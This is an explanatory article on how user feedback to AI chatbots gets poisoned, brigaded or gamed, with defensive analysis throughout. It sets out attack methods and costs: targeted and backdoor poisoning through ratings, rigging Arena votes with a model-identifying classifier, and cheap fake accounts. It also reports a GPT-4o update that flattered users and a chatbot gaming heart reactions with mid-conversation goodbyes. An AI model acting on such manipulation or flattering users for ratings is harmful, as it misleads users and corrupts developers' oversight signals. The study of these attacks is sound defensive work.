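# Poisoning, brigading and gaming of user feedback to AI chatbots

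## How user ratings reach a chatbot

Companies that build AI chatbots ask users to judge the answers. Users can tap a thumb up or down, choose between two answers to the same question, vote on a public leaderboard or type a correction. Any route by which these judgements reach a developer is a feedback channel. Developers use the feedback to train new models, decide which ones to release and find faults. Nearly anyone can open an account and submit dishonest ratings. An attacker may try to make a model repeat a false claim (poisoning), a crowd may vote an answer up or down for reasons that have little to do with the answer (brigading), and a company may try to raise its product's score without improving the product (gaming). How well these attempts work depends on what developers do with the ratings.

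### From the click to the release

When someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet and gives the answer a thumbs-up, the developer's servers store the conversation so far, the answer and the rating. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks through feedback buttons, writes the stored data as triples (x, y, f), for prompt, answer and feedback. The user chooses x and f, while y always comes from the model. A user can therefore reward or punish what the model has written, but can add other text to the answer only by prompting the model to write it.

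Users rate only a small share of a chatbot's messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in 2022. About 31% of its users rated something, but only about 2% of its messages got a thumbs-up. Users of the Meta AI assistant can react to an answer with a heart, called "Love", and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found one on roughly 0.1% of messages. The few users who rate therefore represent everyone else, and a person who rates constantly counts for many users.

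Developers then filter the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers first remove conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. They then group prompts by similarity and discard near-duplicates, cap each character at 3% of the sample and reserve at least 10% for opening turns. These steps serve privacy and variety, though discarding near-duplicates would presumably also reduce a flood of identical prompts. Xu and colleagues filtered by rater, dropping users whose ratings too often contradicted a model's predictions. Han and colleagues did almost no filtering. A safety filter had helped only marginally, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score to limit the damage.

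Developers who train on thumbs-ups alone also need answers to contrast with the ones users liked. Han and colleagues treated every answer without a Love as a negative example. A tenth of the million answers in their training set had Loves, about a hundred times the rate in real traffic. Nie and colleagues rely mainly on trained annotators, who read logged conversations and rank alternative answers, and use the users' own reactions as a secondary signal.

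The developer then trains a candidate model, and staff test it by running it on stored prompts and chatting with it. Next, the developer runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a random group of users while another group keeps the current model. Meta typically gives each group 10% of traffic for a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the data the company compares at this stage. If the candidate does well, the developer releases it, and users start rating its answers. The tap under the carpet answer can thus be used twice, to evaluate the model that wrote the answer and to train its successor.

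### Training against a reward model

No user will sit and rate every answer that a chatbot produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers, and let it do the rating. The usual raw material is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into one score per item, connects the scores to the choices:

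P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a person picks A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between them matters.

Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible (formally, it minimises −log P for each recorded choice). Suppose the gap is currently 1, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. A new label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a new label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore pulls almost three times as hard as one that agrees with them. If the scores were roughly right to begin with, a false label contradicts them and so has the larger effect.

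When users react to a single answer instead of choosing between two, the method changes slightly. Han and colleagues fitted a model that takes a conversation and an answer and predicts the probability that the answer will get a Love reaction.

A reward model extends the influence of both honest and dishonest ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot directly on messages that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and their automatic judge called 85.1% of its replies good, up from 83.3% before. When they first fitted a reward model to the same ratings and used it to label the unrated messages as well, the figure rose to 89.5%. The judge was itself a reward model, so the comparison should be treated with some caution, but overlap with expert-written replies also rose. Xu and colleagues point out that this procedure can smooth out bad labels but can also create new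 ones. A false rating that survives the smoothing affects answers that nobody rated.

With a reward model in hand, the developer has the chatbot write answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unchecked, this would drive the chatbot towards whatever odd text happens to score highest, so the training includes a penalty for straying from the original model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal outcome of the trade-off between reward and penalty:

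new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z only rescales the results so that they add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty, and because the formula divides the reward by β, it turns a slight difference in reward into a large difference in the exponent. Suppose the old model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, with equal rewards, and then false ratings raise B's reward by 0.2. B's share rises to 12% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05. Real training only approximates these figures, but the effect runs in the same direction. The formula also multiplies by the old model's probability, so an answer that the old model almost never gave needs an enormous reward to become common.

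β is not the only dial. Developers usually combine several rewards, and the weight on the users' reactions matters as much as the reactions do. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on predicted Loves. At a weight of 0.1, live users gave 9.7% more Loves than before and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3 they gave 28% more, helpfulness fell by 16%, and the chatbot took to saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users tend to leave a heart when they sign off.

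Nie and colleagues found similar habits. People skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer or a friendly farewell. The researchers concluded that a model fitted to thumbs ratings was unsafe as a direct training target, so they used it to help select training examples instead. The chatbot writes several candidate answers to a logged prompt, scoring models rank them, and the top-ranked answer becomes a training example. The predicted thumbs-up is one of the extra scores in that ranking, so users' ratings still shape the chatbot, but indirectly and less strongly.

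### Tuning directly on pairs or thumbs

A bad reward model spoils everything downstream of it, which is one reason that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives for doing without one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known way to do so, usually called DPO. The trick is to run the formula above backwards. If the ideal new probability follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the new probability. It equals β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

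P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(sA − sB)))

where sA is the logarithm of new over old probability for answer A, and sB is the same for B. The developer now adjusts the chatbot itself until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Every pair raises the winner relative to the loser. At the outset new and old probabilities are equal, the formula gives 50% for every pair, and a false label pulls exactly as hard as a true one.

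DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, and the user with the wine stain saw only one. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it) works with single labels. Hillel and colleagues write the loss for one rated answer as

1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−fβ(s − z)))

with f = 1 for a thumbs-up and f = −1 for a thumbs-down. As before, s is the log ratio of new to old probability, and z measures how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point on that prompt. A thumbs-up pushes the answer's s above z and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The developer can also weight the two kinds of label differently, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, so a thumbs-down need not count the same as a thumbs-up.

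*KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, analyses a case where raters give contradictory labels to two answers to the same prompt. With equal weights, the update favours the answer preferred by most of the people who rated that prompt. A few false labels should therefore be outvoted on a question that thousands of users ask and rate, but they may be the majority on one that hardly anyone else asks. Labels on similar prompts will also have some influence.

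A developer with a reward model can test it against trusted judgements before any chatbot learns from it. DPO and KTO don't use a separate reward model, so the first model the developer can test is the tuned chatbot.

### Leaderboards, release decisions and fault-finding

Some feedback never enters training, and false ratings do a different kind of harm there.

On a public leaderboard such as Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote, and the votes determine each model's rank. False votes change a model's reputation but not its behaviour, at least until a developer starts tuning for the ranking.

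Release decisions concern a whole model at a time, so an attacker could help a worse candidate through or hold a better one back, but could hardly plant a particular claim. OpenAI launched one ChatGPT update in April 2025 because of positive user signals, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. Han and colleagues found that average predicted Loves on a fixed set of prompts tracked the real Love rate across ten model versions (a correlation of 0.95), and they recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to decide on releases. Reactions are so rare that a small number can decide a test. In Han and colleagues' own test, with a million prompts per group, the more cautious of the two new models won by about 1,097 Loves to 1,000, a statistically significant difference. Still, the system assigns users to groups at random, so an attacker would first have to work out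 which model was answering, or the false Loves would go to both models.

Developers also read feedback to find out what is broken. BlenderBot 3's developers asked users who gave a thumbs-down whether the reply was off topic, nonsensical or inappropriate. Nie and colleagues found from failures in live traffic that their characters answered Hindi speakers in English, and they collected new training data to fix it. False complaints here waste engineers' time or hide real ones, but they change the model only if someone believes them and acts on them.

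### Who trains on live ratings

OpenAI said in a post of 2 May 2025 that its April update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company post of 29 April that describes thumbs as part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Meta's two papers document the same practice. Han and colleagues trained directly on predicted Loves for live experiments, while Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs for ranking in a series of public releases that ran to April 2025.

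The code editor Cursor has the fastest loops, and it collects feedback from users as they work. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes extending the method to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. Automated tests before each release can catch a general decline, but this schedule leaves people little time to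 look through the ratings behind an update.

Jain also wrote that most other providers used fixed data sets or paid labellers for training. This is one company's description of its competitors, and accounts from three companies are not enough to establish how common live training has become since then.

OpenAI has not published the weight of the thumbs signal, the number of ratings behind it or any filter against coordinated raters, and it does not say in its post whether thumbs stayed in the reward after the withdrawal. Cursor gives an illustrative reward for its suggestions and only partly describes the reward for Composer. Neither company states how many labels a single account can contribute to an update, so an outsider can't work out how many accounts an attack would need.

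## Poisoning, brigading, gaming and sincere protest

The developer stores the same record whether a thumbs-down comes from a user who disliked the answer, a teenager who clicked it as a joke, or a lobbyist who wants the chatbot to stop mentioning a lawsuit.

People who poison, brigade or game feedback do it for some purpose, whereas trolls give bad input or false ratings for amusement or spite, with no fixed target. Poisoning includes any false judgements meant to make a system trained on them behave as the attacker wants, not only planted falsehoods. The usual example of gaming is the chat-tuned version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena in 2025.

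### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish poisoning, brigading, gaming and sincere protest. Does the rating differ from what the rater thinks of the answer? Is the rater acting together with others? Is the rater pretending to be someone else, or several people? Is the rater trying to bring about one particular result?

| | Insincere | Coordinated | False identity | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
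| Poisoning | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Brigading | Yes, about the answer | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Trolling | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Gaming | Not always | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, the score |
| Sincere protest | No | Often | No | Yes |

Innocent behaviour can also earn a "yes" to any one question. People who leave a heart on a chatbot's goodbye are mostly being polite, so the heart is a poor measure of the answer's quality, but they aren't attacking anything. Paid annotators coordinate by following the same written instructions. Someone who rates honestly from both a work account and a private one counts as two people. A pharmacist who gives a thumbs-down to every answer with the wrong dose of a certain drug has a fixed target, but this is the kind of feedback the developer hopes for.

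Feedback can be innocent even when the answer to all four questions is yes. For example, a developer that wants to test its filters might hire a team to open fifty fake accounts and push one false claim with dishonest ratings. Permission therefore matters too. So does the question the developer asked users, because whether a rating is false depends on the question it answers.

Feedback can lead to a bad result even without poisoning, brigading, gaming or protest. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that its flattering update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company blamed its own use of the ratings and did not mention an attacker. Users apparently liked the flattery and rated it honestly.

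The labels are still useful because the right response depends on which one applies. A developer loses little by discarding a troll's ratings, but it loses information about its product if it discards ratings given in protest.

### Trolls and rude users

The best-known chatbot attacked by trolls is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Some were grossly offensive. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but PCWorld reported that he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believe that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated phrases, the trolls didn't change the underlying model. Neither version involves users rating responses. But the case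 shows that trolls can organise, so coordination doesn't distinguish them from people with a serious aim.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is a better source of evidence, because users could rate its messages and Meta released the data. Xu and colleagues write that about 30% of users held adversarial or toxic conversations, although by their counts such conversations were 26% of the total (60,128 of 227,637). They classed a conversation as hostile if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a single flag was enough in a conversation of 19 messages. They call the split relatively arbitrary, so the figure is a rough measure of hostility, and it doesn't measure false ratings.

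The hostile users' ratings were only slightly less reliable than other users'. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the bot's messages again. In ordinary conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 92% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 85% of messages that nobody had rated. In hostile conversations the figures were 81% and 77%, so a like was still informative, but less so. Complaints were about equally reliable in both groups. Crowdworkers approved of 39% of the messages that ordinary users had marked off topic and 36% of those that hostile users had. The researchers conclude that much of the feedback in hostile conversations was genuine.

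The same data show how hard it is to recognise an insincere rating. Across all conversations, crowdworkers approved of 53% of the messages that users had called nonsensical. Most of those users were presumably not lying. They may have wanted something different from the conversation or been fussier than the crowdworkers.

Publicity also seems to attract more trolls. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements and saw far fewer hostile conversations than it did after the press and social media discovered the bot. After the launch, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A developer that measures hostility in an unpublicized trial may therefore badly underestimate how much it will face later.

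### Removing bad ratings or bad raters

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer can correct for trolls' false labels when using labels from users to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled correctly and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were false. The training set had only 200 messages, to make the task hard enough to show differences.

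To clean the data, the developer splits it into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and has the model predict the labels in the part left out. A label that disagrees with the prediction is suspicious. The developer can then remove the suspicious examples, remove every example from users whose labels disagree too often, or combine the two by removing the worst users entirely and only the suspicious examples from everyone else. The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test data after each treatment. With only honest users and no treatment, the error rate was 4%.

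| Treatment | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls the combination did best, getting most of the way from 31% to the 8% that a perfect filter would achieve. Removing whole users was too blunt on its own, since these trolls also gave some correct labels, which the classifier could have used. It helps to look at the user as well as the example because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. (A poisoner who spreads false ratings over many accounts would give this method much less to go on.)

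Even when the filter works, it removes good examples. Against ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples that the combined method removed were troll examples. When all the users were honest, the three removal methods raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6% because they discarded good labels that looked odd.

Gaslight trolls, the most worrying case, submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and contain no swear words, and label every one safe. All three removal methods left the classifier worse than if the data had not been cleaned. Ju and colleagues think this was partly because nobody else had submitted such messages with the correct label, so the checking model had nothing to compare the false labels with. A poisoner who picks a question that few honest users ask would have the same advantage.

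These trolls were simulated. Ju and colleagues' check on real data was narrower. They used 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations and tried to detect bad messages rather than false ratings. A method that averaged in the same user's other messages did better than one based on each message alone.

When Xu and colleagues later applied the user filter to BlenderBot 3's real ratings, the reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers gave 88.8%, though the comparison somewhat favors the crowdworkers because the test answers also came from annotators. The filter's small gain suggests that it missed most of the bad ratings or, perhaps more likely, that most of the noise came from sincere people who disagreed.

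### A campaign that the owner invited

On 21 June 2025, according to PolitiFact, Elon Musk asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to train Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He wanted statements that were politically incorrect but true. Under the plan described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, users would reply to his post with examples, a new version of Grok would rewrite its training data to add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected data.

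Many of the replies were false. Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

xAI's owner had invited these replies. If users had sent the same claims unprompted, in an organised wave, the episode would look like a textbook attempt at political poisoning, because the claims shared a target, a time and a place. Many of the people who replied probably believed what they wrote, and so answered his question sincerely but wrongly. Others may have been joking. Training on the sincere replies would do the same damage as training on the jokes, and no detector of fake accounts would have caught either.

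Musk's request for politically incorrect facts could also bias a model even if every reply were true. He posted it on his own network, where it would mostly reach people who follow him, and it asked for only one kind of fact. In Musk's view Grok was already biased, since he accused it of parroting the established media, and a developer may reasonably look for feedback from people it thinks its data has missed. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor whom Czopek interviewed, pointed out that every model follows some set of ideals or preferences. But an open call offers no check on which replies are true.

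It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of the replies. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI attributed Grok's praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks on 8 July, which people sometimes connect with the call, to lines in Grok's system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions Grok gets before each conversation. One line told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A company can change such lines in minutes, without ratings or training. xAI had blamed employees for two earlier changes of this kind, in February and May 2025.

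xAI does use its audience to find faults. After the July posts it thanked the "millions of users on X" who help it to see where training could be improved, in a statement that CBS News reported. So complaints on X are a feedback channel as well, and a crowd could presumably try to flood it with false ones.

### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

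The campaign resembled an attack in several ways. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August, which came from only 381 accounts, or about four posts each. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. These came from 6,270 accounts, almost ten posts each, in bursts around OpenAI's announcements. A small group of prolific accounts was therefore making the same demand at the same times, and a detector tuned to timing and repetition would probably have flagged it.

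But these people seem to have been sincere. Lai found signs of emotional attachment to GPT-4o in about 27% of the posts and dependence on it for work in about 13%. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Others cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, which meant giving up the paid service. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in her sample, so some posts may not have come from separate people, but her evidence points to real grievances.

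The campaign did not depend on ratings, either. Wu describes its collective action as circulating petitions, mobilising the community and keeping the issue visible. There is a good reason why the rating buttons would have served it badly. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 31% cited its style or the quality of its responses, which a user can express by rating an answer. But 29% appealed to users' rights and the legitimacy of OpenAI's decision, and a thumbs-down on a GPT-5 answer has no way to carry that complaint. (GPT-4o mini did the formal coding of the posts, so the percentages are approximate.)

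Suppose the protesters had agreed to give a thumbs-down to every GPT-5 answer, good or bad, until OpenAI gave in. That would have been brigading, even though their grievance was sincere, because the ratings would have misreported what they thought of each answer. Anyone who disliked GPT-5's answers and marked them down would have been giving ordinary feedback, even if a hashtag had encouraged them to do it. A developer who saw only the ratings would struggle to distinguish the two groups.

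The Decoder reported that OpenAI, in an exchange with unhappy users on Reddit, acknowledged that heavy downvoting might have hidden some of its replies, because Reddit automatically collapses comments with low scores. If so, users had hidden the answers they were asking for. The votes affected what Reddit displayed, but there is no sign that anyone used them to train a model.

Sincere protesters may also be unrepresentative of users as a whole. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the retirement date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

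It is debatable whether the protesters or OpenAI were right. The protesters knew better than OpenAI what the model did for them, and the company admitted that it had first removed the model too abruptly. But OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so it was trying to reduce some of what the protesters valued. A developer can take a protest seriously without basing its decision on the number of posts.

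### Planting text on the web

Companies that want a chatbot to favour their products can write text that the chatbot will read, which is easier than rating its answers. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that sellers had been covertly spamming the forum in the hope that chatbots would pick up the posts. This is good evidence of a commercial motive, though it comes from the moderators and not from the sellers or the AI companies. The reported spamming did not involve rating a chatbot's answers.

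Others do it to damage the models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that, in August 2026, was trying to fill future training data with misleading material, partly as a protest. One Reddit group on the subject had gained 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). After posts announcing that Donald Trump had died of rabies, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story for a while. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the group was clearly satirical.

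People plant text for some of the same reasons they submit false ratings, and the practice is similarly hard to define. Robbie Ford, a media researcher, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on your perspective. Unlike someone who submits false ratings, a person who plants text writes the false claim directly and doesn't have to get the model to produce it first. If the chatbot searches the web while answering, planted text can also take effect without any training, which is presumably how the rabies story got through. Koebler quotes researchers who got AI agents to produce spam fairly consistently with a snippet of just 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia.

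Planted text is also public, unlike ratings, which only the developer sees. Moderators can read the text, journalists can quote it and anyone can check whether a chatbot has repeated it.

### Confirmed attacks on live ratings

There is very little public evidence of attacks on the ratings behind production chatbots. Microsoft confirmed an attack on Tay, but not one that used ratings. Meta found hostile users and unreliable feedback on BlenderBot 3, a research system, but did not report an organised campaign to corrupt its training. OpenAI attributed its flattering update to its own choices. xAI blamed instructions for its chatbot's behaviour. In these accounts, no company confirms that outsiders changed a production model by rating its answers falsely, and the commercial cases above used web text. Researchers have poisoned models with false ratings in the laboratory, so the attack is possible,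 but it is unclear how often anyone tries it on a live product.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an attack becomes public only if the developer notices it and chooses to publish. Attacks are hard to notice because a successful one looks like a change in what users prefer, and it may affect only a topic that few people ask about. Publishing is unattractive because it embarrasses the company and may help future attackers.

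A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened if developers rarely notice or publish them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten attacks took place, and that the developer had a 20% chance of noticing each one and a 25% chance of publishing an attack it noticed. Each attack then has a 5% chance of becoming known, and the chance that none of the ten does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone who had thought ten attacks and no attacks equally likely should, after hearing of none, lower the probability of ten attacks from 50% to about 37%. If the chances of noticing and publishing were 90% each, all ten attacks would go unreported less than once in ten million times, so hearing of none would almost rule out ten attacks. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

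There is some reason to think attacks really are uncommon. Planting text is easier than manipulating feedback, and the attacker can see at once whether it worked. Hostile users of BlenderBot 3 mostly didn't bother to rate dishonestly. But an attacker with a specific aim has more patience than a bored user, and BlenderBot 3 was a research demo, so attackers had little to gain from corrupting it.

Companies could provide better evidence without revealing their filters. Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, a number that helps an attacker very little. If OpenAI or Meta published a similar count of the ratings they discard as coordinated or fake, outsiders would at least know how often the companies detect manipulation.

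## What an attacker can do and what it costs

No company has confirmed an attack on its live ratings, so we have to infer the most likely attackers from what an attack would require. Security researchers start with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Many published attacks work only under threat models that don't fit an ordinary chatbot user.

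### Goals

The standard names for poisoning attacks come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Availability poisoning makes the chatbot's answers generally worse for everyone. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on one topic, for example by making it praise a particular mattress. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden trigger, so the model behaves normally until a certain word or phrase appears in the prompt.

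According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who tries to make a model worse overall just by flipping labels may need to corrupt a large percentage of the data, and the developer's usual performance measures will normally reveal the drop. Changing the model's behavior on one topic takes far fewer false labels and barely affects those measures, and they call such attacks notoriously hard to defend against. An attack on a group of similar examples needs more poisoned examples as the group gets larger, so changing a chatbot's answers about mattresses should take fewer than changing its answers about medicine. Most of this research used classifiers, many of them for images, so the exact numbers may not carry over to chatbots.

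A backdoor also requires somebody to type the trigger after the model is released. This is easy for an attacker who wants to use the backdoor personally. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned human feedback that turns a word into a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. To affect other people, the attacker would have to pick a word those people already use, such as a brand name, and then the attack is hardly different from targeted poisoning.

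The taxonomy has no category for an attacker who wants to change a chatbot's rank. But a leaderboard such as Arena fits a Bradley–Terry score for each chatbot to the votes, so the leaderboard is arguably a small trained model, and false votes are targeted poisoning of it.

### Levels of access

The weakest attacker can only rate existing messages. The ordinary trolls in Ju and colleagues' simulation had this limit, since they received messages and controlled only the labels.

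A chatbot user can choose the prompt and rate the answer, but can't write it. Hillel and colleagues' attack through feedback buttons assumes this level of access, as do the two main studies of vote rigging on Arena. The situation is roughly the opposite of what the NIST taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, where the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them.

A stronger attacker also writes the answers that the developer compares, and can put a false claim, word for word, into the preferred answer in a preference pair. NIST's term "training data control" covers inserting or modifying training examples, so an experiment that grants full control of this kind gives the attacker more power than a thumbs button does. Contractors who write sample answers have this access. Users may have it too if the developer trains on typed corrections, which is a reason to treat a correction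 box with more suspicion than a thumbs button.

The strongest attacker works for the developer or a data supplier. An employee might relabel thousands of preference pairs at once, switch off a filter or change the weight of a reward. NIST calls this kind of access "model control" and "source code control". An insider doesn't need fake accounts, so the cost calculations for outsiders don't apply.

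What attackers can do depends on their knowledge of the system as well as their access to it. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack they know little or nothing beyond its outputs, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Someone rating a commercial chatbot is close to the black-box case, because they can't see the reward, the filters or how many other people rated the same thing.

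*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) assumes a slightly more capable attacker. Arena hides which models wrote the two answers until the user votes, so the attacker trains a classifier to recognise the target's writing. This requires a list of the competing models and the ability to query each one directly. That assumption is reasonable for models on public sale, but an outsider could not query an unreleased model.

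*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an attacker might have: the record of past votes, the names of the models, the odds of each pairing, and a period when nobody else is voting. By their account, a real attacker on Arena has none of these and must work from the published scores. Their first experiment grants all four, and they present its results as an upper bound. Those results therefore don't show what an ordinary user could achieve.

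### The cost formula

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as follows:

total = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + one-time preparation

accounts needed = actions ÷ actions allowed per account, rounded up

An action is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not they then vote. The target model is usually not one of the two models Arena shows, so the attacker needs many more actions than false votes.

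To prepare, an attacker collects sample answers to train the classifier. Huang and colleagues budgeted at most $2.20 per prompt for 50 answers from each of 30 models, or at most $440 for the 200 prompts they used. If the site has no defences, one account can do everything and the actions cost almost nothing, so preparation is nearly the whole cost.

Each defence changes a particular term in the attacker's cost. Requiring a login raises the price per account. A rate limit lowers the number of actions allowed per account, and detection has much the same effect, because a blocked account can't vote again. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, raises the price per action. A site can also refuse to count votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker then needs a new prompt and a new classifier every time, which adds $2.20 to each action.

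The formula also works for thumbs ratings on a chatbot, but the preparation is different. The user normally knows which model is answering, so they don't need a classifier, but they do need prompts that get the model to write the answer they want to reward.

### The price of an account

Many sites ask new users to type in a code sent to their phone. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these fees daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

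| By country | Price | By platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). They are a little higher than they look because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary user's. If the buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account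 would cost about $1.24 from the worse vendor and 29 cents from the better one.

The fee also covers only the code. If a site gives more weight to established accounts, the attacker would have to wait for a new account to age or buy an older one, which would probably cost more.

These averages cover social networks, shops and messaging apps, so applying them to chatbots is an extrapolation. They may be too high for ChatGPT, because people generally don't need to verify a phone number to create an account or use it, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* OpenAI does require phone verification for a first API key, which lets a programmer's software use its models, and it limits each number to three verifications (*How many times can I use the same phone number*). Someone who only wants to rate answers doesn't need an API key, so that limit doesn't stop them.

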